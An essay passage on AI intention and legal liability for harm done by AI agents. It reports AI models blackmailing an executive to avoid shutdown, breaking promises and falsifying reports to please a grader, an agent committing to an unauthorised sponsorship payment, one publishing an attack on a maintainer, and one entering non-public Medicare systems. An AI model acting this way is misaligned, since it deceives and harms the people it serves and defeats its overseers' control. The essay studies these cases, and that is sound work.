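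This makes a model's intentions depend uncomfortably on what investigators are able to do. A model shouldn't lose its goals because somebody invents a better way to read its internal workings. List's way around this is to treat a successful explanation as evidence of a goal, rather than as what having a goal consists in. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability itself.

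On a functional account, the evidence points to an internal state that functions as a goal by steadily steering behaviour towards some result, while other states keep track of the world. List adds that such a state controls an action if the system would not have acted as it did without the state, and would have acted the same way in similar circumstances with it. A single lie therefore proves little, particularly when software chooses each word partly by chance. If the agent tells nine customers out of ten about the leaks when the stakes are the same, its lie to Hazel looks more like an isolated error than a consistent policy.

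Sceptics object that language models contradict themselves too readily to have stable states of this kind. List cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate internal representations could help a model to predict text, and that whether it has beliefs is therefore largely an empirical question. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that encode places and dates. Both points concern beliefs, though, and evidence that a model represents the world accurately doesn't show that it has intentions.

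Other philosophers think any purpose in a model's output comes from people. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, require an agent to maintain itself, generate its own standards of success, and initiate its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar qualifies because it builds its own membrane, needs the sugar to survive, and propels itself. A language model doesn't build itself, other people chose the function that scores it, and it produces output only when prompted. Barandiaran and Almendros call its output "purpose-structured", because the model learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and "purpose-bound", because later training keeps the output within limits that make sense to people. On this account, the lie to Hazel sounds purposeful because the model learned from text by salesmen who were trying to make sales.

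A court in Singapore took a similar approach to a much simpler program. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes the case, *Quoine v B2C2*. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange left a trading program without market data, and the program traded at about 250 times the going rate, a price its programmer had set nine months earlier for an empty market. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake the other side had exploited. Because the program always gave the same output for the same input, the court considered what the programmer knew when writing it. Nobody could show that the programmer had planned to profit from a mistake, and the exchange lost.

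Borrowed purposes explain that program well because a person chose the price. They explain Rupert's agent less well, since none of the people whose purposes it might have borrowed wanted Hazel in particular to believe anything about a roof. A borrowed goal can also become one's own, as it does for the woman who books a flight to Lisbon at her brother's suggestion. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that her goals belong to a life she has to keep going, while a model has nothing at stake. That difference may well affect whether anyone can wrong a model, but it seems less relevant to whether a model can steer towards a result. Barandiaran and Almendros also accept that memory, planning and tools make a model less purely reactive.

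Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, propose a third view, that chatbots are like actors improvising a part. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot may not have picked anything, because if the user regenerates the final answer, it can name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. They suggest that a chatbot hasn't settled on a single character either, and that the system behind the characters has no goals of its own. Rupert's agent may have been playing a pushy salesman, and a fresh run might have produced a scrupulous one.

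This would explain why Dennis's chatbot so easily began talking about "our plan". But Shanahan and colleagues also warn that a system playing a dangerous role can do real harm if it can send emails or use other tools. An actor who plays Iago doesn't want to ruin Othello, but if he stayed in character all week and sent forged letters to real husbands, nobody would accept that he was only acting. The more consistently a model plays one part across different tasks and users, the less it matters whether it is only playing a role or has the goal itself.

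### A test with numbers

Shanahan has also warned against using words such as "intends" to describe AI systems. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a testable definition of the word. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it, if that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not water them.

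Suppose a sale is worth 10 to Rupert's agent, on whatever scale its training gave it, and lying subtracts 1. Hazel will buy only if she believes the roof has never leaked. The mechanic who patched the roof will read the conversation later, and a lie will annoy him, but his annoyance makes no difference to the agent.

| Situation | Value of lying | Value of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 |
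| Hazel will believe that the roof is sound, whatever the agent writes | 9 | 10 |
| The mechanic will be annoyed, whatever the agent writes | 9 | 0 |

Lying scores 9 and honesty scores 0. If Hazel were going to believe the falsehood anyway, honesty would score 10 and lying 9, so the agent lied in order to make her believe it. If the mechanic were going to be annoyed anyway, honesty would still score 0, so his annoyance was a side effect and played no part in the agent's reason for lying.

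The full definition has to cope with agents that have several reasons and with chance. It works in four steps:

1. Take the policy that the agent followed, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and an alternative that it could have followed.
2. Choose a set of outcomes, and the circumstances in which to guarantee each of them. In those circumstances, each outcome stays as it would have been under the policy that the agent followed.
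3. Compare expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. With the outcomes guaranteed, the alternative must be worth at least as much to the agent as its actual policy was.
4. Remove anything unnecessary. If a smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would pass the comparison, the larger set doesn't count.

An example with Hazel's sister shows why the definition allows for a set of outcomes. Suppose the sister is reading along, and each sister will buy a cheaper caravan, worth 5 to the agent, if she believes the lie. Lying is still worth 9. If only Hazel's belief were guaranteed, honesty would be worth 5, so the agent would still lie. If both beliefs were guaranteed, honesty would be worth 10, and the agent would do better by being honest. The agent therefore intended both beliefs, although neither explains the lie by itself.

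The mechanic's case shows why the last step is necessary. Guaranteeing both Hazel's belief and the mechanic's annoyance also makes honesty worth 10, so without that step the annoyance would count as something the agent intended. The restriction to particular circumstances excludes outcomes that happen by luck. If the chat window sometimes freezes before the lie appears, and Hazel gets tired of waiting and buys anyway, the agent did not intentionally cause that sale.

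All of this depends on what the agent believes. If it had misread the service record and believed the roof was sound, it would have intended Hazel to believe that too, but it would not have intended to deceive her.

Nobody can look up what a sale is worth to a model, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the experimenter guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always makes the best choice, however its surroundings change, and that switches policy only when the new one is strictly better. They apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin that is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one trained agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end as usual, so getting the coin had not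 been its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. In ordinary levels, the two agents could easily have looked the same to an observer.

Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, now an old model. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned bananas, but carried on if the user mentioned apples. By their test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana". However, the experimenters had given it that goal, so the result shows that a model can pursue a goal, but not whether it has goals of its own.

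In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach him, because it refused once he said he already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest that the word "C-4" may have made the model recognise what it was translating, or may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Adding a sentence to the prompt is a clumsy way to guarantee an outcome because it also gives the model new information.

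The test still helps with the Florida conversations. Here, it is whether ChatGPT would have answered differently about when the student union was busiest if the shooting had been certain to happen whatever it wrote. It presumably gives the same answer to a student who wants to avoid the lunch crowd, and nothing in the published messages suggests that its reply depended on a crime. If the reply didn't depend on one, ChatGPT would have lacked the conscious intent that Florida's rule on principals requires, even if it counted as a person.

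### What a court would want to know

Ward and colleagues define only direct intent. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car. Their definition treats the car's destruction as an unintended side effect. Criminal courts are often less lenient about harm that a person knew they would cause. Ashton therefore builds definitions from case law, reasoning that these would protect programmers better in court than a theory from psychology or ethics.

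Ashton first lists what an algorithm needs before the question of intent arises. It must be able to perceive some of the state of the world, choose actions that change it, predict their results with a causal model of its own, follow plans, and prefer some results to others. A program that picks actions at random would not meet these requirements. One such program, the Random Darknet Shopper, bought items for a Swiss art exhibition, including Ecstasy tablets. The prosecutor dropped the case after establishing that nobody was going to sell or take the tablets.

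An agent that has the equipment directly intends a result, in Ashton's definition, if it meets four conditions:

- **Free agency:** it could have acted differently.
- **Knowledge:** it was able to observe or infer the result.
- **Foreseeable causality:** by its own estimate, the action could cause the result.
- **Aim:** it aimed at the result or, failing clear evidence of that, it had an alternative that was less likely to cause the result.

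An agent can intend a result that is unlikely. A sniper who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill, and an agent that tells an unconvincing lie still intends to deceive. The result also doesn't have to happen, because intention depends on the agent's state when it acts.

Under Ashton's definition, oblique intent also covers side effects that are almost certain only if the agent's plan succeeds. Someone who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect insurance may think it probably won't go off. He still obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, because they are almost certain if he gets what he wants. By the same reasoning, Rupert's agent obliquely intended to annoy the mechanic if it was nearly sure he would read the lie.

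The weak point is the second half of the condition about aim. A bus driver who sets off in the morning can foresee that she might crash, and staying at home would have made a crash less likely. Taken literally, the definition implies that she directly intends to crash. Ashton defends the clause as reflecting how courts infer aims from conduct, but concedes that a self-driving car that always minimised bad outcomes might never leave the garage. Choosing the riskier option can be good evidence of an aim, but if it were enough to constitute one, direct intent would be no different from mere risk-taking.

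Many AI systems never explicitly plan ahead, but Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that this doesn't rule out intention. They discuss agents that learn by trial and error which action works best in each situation, and afterwards simply look up the answer. People act from habit in much the same way, and philosophers commonly count habitual actions as intentional. Ashton and Franklin borrow an account of intention from the legal philosopher Antony Duff that doesn't require planning. On this account, someone acts with an intention if she wants a result, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief.

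It is hard to see what an agent with no model of the world believes about Hazel. It might only have a habit of typing sentences that have worked before. People's habits also tend to begin as things they consciously meant to do, while a trained model's habits may not.

### Siding with the grader

Better evidence about models' goals comes from an experiment on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. During training, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what the grader is supposed to reward, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader actually rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the right things, watching the model's behavior won't show which it has learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

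The researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They further trained copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task whatever it takes, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used training because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt or suspect a test.

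Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had said the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time if they had said it wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. A similar pattern appeared in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

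Højmark and colleagues also tested matters of taste, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Their documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set the other authorities against one another, so it hadn't just become more obedient to any authority the documents mentioned.

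The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one authority. It identified the right authority in most cases, though it struggled with a model meant to please users. They then applied it to two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On a question of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

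This is fairly strong evidence for a goal in the functional sense. The experimenters changed what the model believed about its grader, and its behaviour changed accordingly across tasks with little else in common. List's test of control requires this kind of evidence too. But the evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and the extra training may have altered the copies in ways nobody noticed. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency a model can show in one kind of task and not in another. They also leave open whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

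If Rupert's agent has a tendency like this, and its training rewarded closed sales, that would explain the lie. The agent may be able to explain that Rupert values his reputation and that the developer wants honesty, and still write whatever it expects to score well.

### Blackmail in an invented company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025), a better-known study from the AI company Anthropic, is harder to interpret. It tested 16 models from several developers as email agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model's instructions gave it a goal, and the emails revealed that the company's new direction conflicted with that goal, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When the researchers removed both the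 goal conflict and the threat of replacement, the blackmail stopped.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a description of this work. According to that description, the harmful choices were intentional and came from deliberate strategic reasoning, but the researchers knew of no such case in real use at the time.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticize research on AI scheming, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Enthusiastic researchers believed chimpanzees were signing sentences, until a closer look at recordings of one of them, Nim Chimpsky, showed that many of his signs were copied from his teachers or prompted by them. Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research similarly relies too much on striking anecdotes, attributes human traits too freely, and lacks a clear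 theory of what would count as scheming.

Their criticism applies with some force to the blackmail. The scenario supplied a goal, a threat, a secret and a deadline, and left the model few other options. A model trained on many thrillers might continue such a story with blackmail. Removing the threat and the conflict was a proper control, and it shows that the blackmail depended on them. It doesn't show that a model has a wish to survive that persists from one conversation to the next. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that it didn't blackmail just because it thought it was being tested, but the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

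The o3 experiment withstands the same criticism better because it compares opposite conditions and includes models whose aims the experimenters knew in advance. But the quoted excerpts of reasoning are anecdotes, and Højmark and colleagues say they picked the striking ones.

If the behaviour in either result turns out to depend on the situation, that does not make it harmless. A person who blackmails someone only when he is cornered has still committed blackmail, and he intended to do it, even if the intention was brief. The blackmail experiment leaves uncertain whether the models already had a goal or acquired one from the scenario.

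### Why a goal isn't guilt

Even if Rupert's agent did intend to deceive Hazel, in the functional sense, that alone would not make it blameworthy. Blame also requires some grasp of moral matters, which the dog that dirtied the carpet lacked. List agrees and adds that an AI system could have goals, alternatives and control over its actions without being conscious.

The comparison with a dog may overstate or understate current models' abilities. In one of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected, the model describes its own plan as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and then carries it out, which no dog has ever done. But classifying an act as deception doesn't require caring that it is wrong, and a person who could recite every moral rule but was incapable of caring about any of them might not deserve blame. Ashton leaves moral understanding out of the definition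 of intent, on the principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. That may be sensible for a court, but it means that meeting the definition isn't enough to show that an algorithm deserves blame.

Rupert might try to use the agent's intention as an excuse. Ashton notes that in law, if someone carelessly creates a situation and another person voluntarily takes advantage of it, the second person's act can break the chain of responsibility. A man who leaves a ladder against a wall isn't normally guilty of the burglary that follows. If the agent chose to lie, Rupert could compare it to the burglar.

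The rule makes sense because the burglar can be held responsible for the burglary, but nobody can sue the agent or send it to prison. The agent is more like a fierce dog. The dog may be determined to bite the postman, but an owner who knows this and leaves the gate open is at fault because of what the dog wants. Similarly, if Rupert had seen the agent lie about leaks before, its goal would strengthen the case against him. The same is true of a developer that rewarded sales in training and never checked how the model achieved them. In California, AB 316 would rule out Rupert's excuse in any case.

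Finding an intention in the model could even help to hold the people behind it liable. Ashton explains that in English law, a person is normally liable for helping or encouraging a crime only if somebody else commits it, and an algorithm's actions are not crimes. Ashton suggests that a clear definition of intent for algorithms would make it harder for an owner to claim ignorance of what the system was doing. Finding intent in the system would not prove that the owner shared it, but the owner would have to explain why he hadn't checked for it.

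### Punishing the machine or judging its owners

Some lawyers have considered punishing the machine itself. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) examine what they call hard AI crimes, in which a system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, although nobody used the system for that purpose. In Ashton's summary, they hold that someone is criminally culpable if their behaviour shows too little regard for legally protected interests. An AI system might show this disregard if it has goals, forms strategies to achieve them, is aware of what the law requires, and breaks the law anyway. They suggest that a court could infer the system's intention from actions that make a result more likely.

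Abbott and Sarch see a case for punishing such a system. A conviction might acknowledge what the victims suffered, and a penalty that cost the developer money might make it more careful. But they reject the idea because it could mean giving AI systems some form of legal personality, and modest changes to the law that applies to people would achieve much the same. Punishment may also add little, since a developer can retrain or withdraw a model that lies without waiting for a verdict.

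In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) hold that current AI systems don't have intentions as people do, and they worry that this could let companies escape laws that depend on intention. They propose judging the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI systems by objective standards. A court would ask whether those parties took reasonable care, or would treat them as intending the foreseeable results of their actions, without having to look for a state of mind in the machine. Ayres and Balkin also think that using a machine in place of a human agent should not lower the standard of care anyone owes.

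Evidence such as that from Højmark and colleagues makes the premise that models lack intentions less secure than it was in 2024, at least if functional goals count as intentions. The proposal still holds, because an objective standard works equally well whether or not the model has goals. Abbott and Sarch take the guilt of machines more seriously but can accept most of the proposal, and both pairs of lawyers end up looking for a person who should have acted differently.

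Objective standards fit some laws poorly. Ashton and Franklin point out that in certain offences the intention is what makes the conduct wrong. A company may cut its prices, for example, but competition law often forbids cuts intended to drive a rival out of business. If an algorithm sets the prices and the law treats it as having no intentions, the rule becomes unenforceable. Replacing the rule with a standard of reasonable care would mean deciding which price cuts are careless instead of which are meant to eliminate a rival.

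Hazel would run into the same problem if she sued for deceit. Under the English test Ashton sets out, she would have to show that someone made a false statement of fact, knew it was false, and intended her to act on it, and that she acted on it and suffered a loss as a result. The agent made the statement, and perhaps had the knowledge and the intention, but she can't sue it. Rupert can pay, but he didn't know what the agent had told her. Ayres and Balkin would let a court treat Rupert much as if a human salesman had told the lie for him. Hazel could then recover the cost of the roof without proving that Rupert or the agent meant to deceive her.

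## Who is answerable when an AI agent does harm that nobody asked for?

Rupert and his lying agent are invented, but in three real incidents in 2026 a person or company also gave an AI agent an ordinary job, and the agent did something harmful that its instructions hadn't mentioned.

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings there. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), which draws on a New York Times report from March, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman while Heyneman slept. By morning it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to look for a way in, but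 he learned about the sponsorship only after the agent had agreed to it.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. In February, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to Matplotlib's code. Shambaugh turned it down, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, according to Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The person running the agent later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their explanation in a post that appears in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, respond to comments and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand,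 but heard about the angry reaction afterwards and left the agent running for six more days.

In June, OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it didn't plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to the company's statement, quoted in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding the figure, it gained access to non-public parts of a data service run for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records.

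Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach at the time. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, according to a timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later.

### The responsibility gap

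Nobody seems to have wanted any of these harms, unless the operator's account is untrue. The philosopher Andreas Matthias thought that learning machines would often leave people in this position, and he named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
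2. A machine that learns acts on patterns it has picked up, not on rules a programmer wrote, so sometimes neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does.
3. The machine isn't a fit target for blame either.
4. So some harms call for blame that nobody deserves.

Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have made clear they want to surrender. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. But the weapon's programmers may have warned the army that it might choose the wrong targets, and the commander who sent it didn't choose this target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

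The argument's first premise is its weakest, because it doesn't specify what people must be able to predict. Rathbun's operator could hardly have foreseen a post about Shambaugh, but knew that the agent was writing in public about its dealings with other people and that nobody was checking what it wrote. Running it that way looks like negligence, and perhaps recklessness. In many supposed responsibility gaps, someone is answerable for taking an unreasonable risk of something like the harm that occurred, even though nobody intended it.

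This reply doesn't cover cases in which everyone took reasonable care. If hidden rot brings a tree down on a greenhouse, people call it an accident and stop looking for a culprit. They find it harder to accept that damage done by an AI agent was an accident, because the agent seems to have chosen what to do, as a culprit would. But if the agent can't deserve blame, the harm it does in these cases is also an accident, even if it looks like wrongdoing.

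In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens suggested that a sufficiently senior person could fill the gap by agreeing in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. As with List's liability transfer, victims would have somebody to turn to, but that person would take on a duty to answer and to pay, not guilt, just as a mother who promises to pay for any window her son breaks isn't guilty of breaking it.

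John Danaher argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and leaving them to a machine can spare people a burden. A doctor with two dying patients and one bed might be grateful for this relief. But the argument doesn't fit the three incidents, because in each the agent could have stopped and reported that it was stuck. A gap is also easier to tolerate if money can repair most of the damage, as it could for Heyneman but not for Sparrow's soldiers.

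### Where did the agent leave the plan?

Yao thinks courts should spend less time on what anybody intended. A person's intent is hard to prove from a vague instruction, and researchers can't yet read a model's workings well enough for a court to rely on their findings. Yao wants courts to ask instead at which step the agent departed from what it was authorised to do, and whose job it was to prevent that.

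Yao uses Bratman's conditions for shared activity as a checklist to find the step, without suggesting that AI systems meet them. An agent that breaks a goal into steps and adjusts to feedback creates an illusion of a shared plan, and people who trust the illusion check less. When something goes wrong, a court can look for the condition that failed. In the Davos case, the plans didn't interlock, because Heyneman's plan had no place for a sponsorship.

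Yao distinguishes three types of interaction and matches each to legal doctrines that courts already apply to people and products.

| Type of interaction | Doctrine | Who tends to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| **Pure tool use:** the person controls every step, as with a calculator | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective or lacks a proper warning |
| **Collaborative planning, agent follows person:** the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
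| **Collaborative planning, person follows AI system:** the system recommends and the person acts | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional who didn't check, or the developer if the system hid how uncertain its advice was |
| **Autonomous drift:** the agent replaces the person's goal with one nobody gave it | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability | The developer |

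The control test distinguishes employees from contractors by who directs how the work is done. An employer who directs the work is generally liable for an employee's carelessness, but a householder who asks a plumber to fix a leak and leaves the method to him generally isn't liable if the plumber is careless. "Frolic and detour" concerns employees who depart from their assigned work. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist while stopping for a sandwich, his employer probably has to pay, but probably not if the driver has abandoned his round to spend the day at the seaside.

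Yao uses *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) as an example of people following an AI system's advice. In that case, New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers were at fault for not checking the citations, but Yao thinks the developer might share the liability if the software presented invented cases as though it had retrieved them from a database.

The doctrines about contractors and employees work less well when a machine replaces the human. When the law doesn't hold the householder or the employer liable, the victim can still sue the plumber or the driver. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so Yao shifts liability to the developer for building an agent with too few limits. The old doctrines don't require this, since a shop that sells a plumber a blowtorch isn't normally liable if he burns down a house with it. Yao could answer that the developer built the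 agent that did the harm, while the shop only supplied a tool. That is a good reason to hold developers liable, but it comes from product liability rather than the law of contractors.

### Logs and the "Reasonable Agent"

Yao's main evidence is the interaction log, a complete, timestamped record of what the user typed and of the agent's output, tool use and intermediate reasoning. A court would use the log to classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident, because an agent can follow instructions for hours and then depart from them.

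Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard. Despite the name, its duties fall on the companies that build and offer agents, and it has four parts:

- **Confirmation:** before a high-risk action, such as one that costs a lot, affects outsiders or is hard to undo, the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for a yes.
- **Transparency:** the agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is whenever somebody might rely on its advice for an important decision.
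- **Grounding:** during long tasks, the agent keeps checking that it is still pursuing the user's goal, especially when it enters sensitive territory.
- **Logging:** the company keeps records that nobody can secretly alter. If records are missing, a court may assume the worst about the company that should have kept them.

Judges could apply much of this without understanding machine learning. Deciding whether an agent asked before it spent $31,000 is much easier than deciding whether its output was reasonable.

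If a user deliberately switches off the confirmations, Yao would hold the user responsible for more of the harm, provided the choice was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. Permission to "send replies autonomously" wouldn't cover inventing damaging claims about a stranger.

### Applying the test

Yao uses four questions to classify harmful steps. The table applies these questions to the three incidents. Yao discusses the first two but not the Medicare breach.

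| Question | Davos | Attack on Shambaugh | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | Yes, a speaking slot or meetings | Yes, fixing bugs and blogging about the work | Yes, finding a spending figure |
| Do the agent's own steps connect that goal to the harm? | Yes, since sponsoring the event was a way in | Disputed | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| Was the harmful step within the agent's permissions? | Not on the reported facts | Disputed, since it was free to publish but had no order to attack | No |
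| Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? | Yes | Yes, by the operator's account | Yes |

The case is collaborative planning if the agent's steps connect the goal to an unauthorised means. It is drift if nothing connects them, or if the agent has taken up a new goal of its own. The answer to the last question determines whether the agent should have asked first, but not which type of case it is.

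In the Davos case, it is fairly clear how to divide responsibility between Heyneman and the agent's developer. Heyneman set the goal and the agent chose the means, and Yao thinks a general request to arrange access shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment. The developer or deployer may be liable if it let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly let the agent make contracts at its own discretion.

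Even here, Yao concedes that the ordinary language of authorisation can be read either way. "Arrange for me to speak at Davos" could include paying, since people do pay to attend such events, and Heyneman himself eventually did. Fortune (2026) reported that FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, warned in December 2025 of agents that act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". The actual and intended scope can differ. A user who ticks a box allowing an agent to "complete bookings" has actually authorised expensive ones, even if she only had a £60 train ticket in mind.

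The Swiss businessman wasn't party to Heyneman's instructions, so their wording can't settle what he was entitled to believe. Agency law can bind people to a deal they never authorised if they gave the other side good reason to think their agent could make it. *Delegating to Machines: The Legal Fine Print*, a set of slides from a March 2026 legal conference, therefore describes human confirmation as "legal evidence" as well as good design. Fortune (2026) makes a similar point about purchases by AI agents. Even if investigators match the user, the provider and the agent across different companies' records, they still need proof that the user authorised that particular task.

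The attack on Shambaugh is much harder to classify. Yao treats the writing of the post as drift, because the operator hadn't asked for anything like it. But Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code. If he is right, the attack was a nasty means to the goal the operator had set, and it belongs under collaborative planning by Yao's sorting rule. If the agent drifted, the developer is liable and the operator isn't, but if it chose a bad means, the operator's liability depends on what the operator controlled or knowingly approved.

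It isn't even obvious who the developer would be. The operator ran the agent with OpenClaw, software that people install on their own machines, and switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. A file describing the agent's personality included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". The agent could edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about standing down had appeared.

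The control test also has the awkward consequence of reducing operators' responsibility when they give up control, as this one did by telling the agent "You respond, dont ask me". Users would then be safest if they left the means as open as possible. Contractor law partly remedies this, because someone who hires a plainly unfit contractor can be at fault for choosing him. Yao reaches a similar result by asking how much freedom the operator knowingly granted and whether the operator ignored warning signs. The six days after the post appeared matter a great deal here, because the operator knew by then what the agent was capable of and corrected it only by telling it to "act more professional".

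Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent produced the post by itself, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. So he sees a one in four chance that the attack expressed a person's intention. A full log would probably settle this, but the only independent record covers what the agent did on GitHub, the site where it offered its code.

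Responsibility for the Medicare breach is the easiest of the three to assign. The control test is meant to divide liability between a user and a developer, and OpenAI was both. It set the task, built the model, and ran it without the full set of safeguards. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed government websites in unauthorised ways, and apologises.

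OpenAI can be responsible for the breach without having intended it. The company says the model was still looking for the spending figure when it explored the system. If so, the model had a goal in the functional sense, and it got into the system to achieve that goal. This would be misalignment even though the model had no separate goal of its own, because it did its assigned task by a means its developer hadn't wanted.

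People at OpenAI, not a model, were responsible for the delay in reporting the breach. They knew about it for four weeks before they wrote to Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the response had not been good enough, as Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The government now plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A penalty for late reporting would be simple to apply because it wouldn't depend on why the agent did what it did.

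The scope of authorisation is less clear for another website that OpenAI's agents visited, that of Victoria's health department. OpenAI says it is uncertain how much of the information the agents retrieved there should have been accessible. OpenAI's instructions could not settle that, because a developer can authorise its agent to look for a figure, but only a website's owner can decide what outsiders may read on it.

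### What a log leaves out

A log shows what people typed, which can differ from what they meant. Rathbun's operator denied ordering the attack, but the published statement contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences are denials, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not". An agent's log may contain hundreds of messages of five or ten words, with much less context for catching such mistakes. The agent's recorded reasoning for a step may also differ from what produced that step.

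Approvals are hard to interpret too. Suppose Ruth, a choir's treasurer, asks an agent to book a hall for a concert. The agent asks her to approve the date, the number of chairs, the deposit and twenty other things. One request is "Accept the venue's standard terms?" She presses "yes", as she has for everything else. The terms make the choir pay for any damage to the hall's antique organ, and during the concert a water pipe bursts and floods the organ.

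The log contains Ruth's approval at the point where Yao's standard requires one. She intended to accept the terms, but only under that description, and she didn't intend to insure an organ because she didn't know there was one. The hall may still be able to hold the choir to the contract, as it could if she had signed a paper form without reading it. It is much less clear that her "yes" should protect the agent's developer, which chose to put the organ and the chairs in identical boxes.

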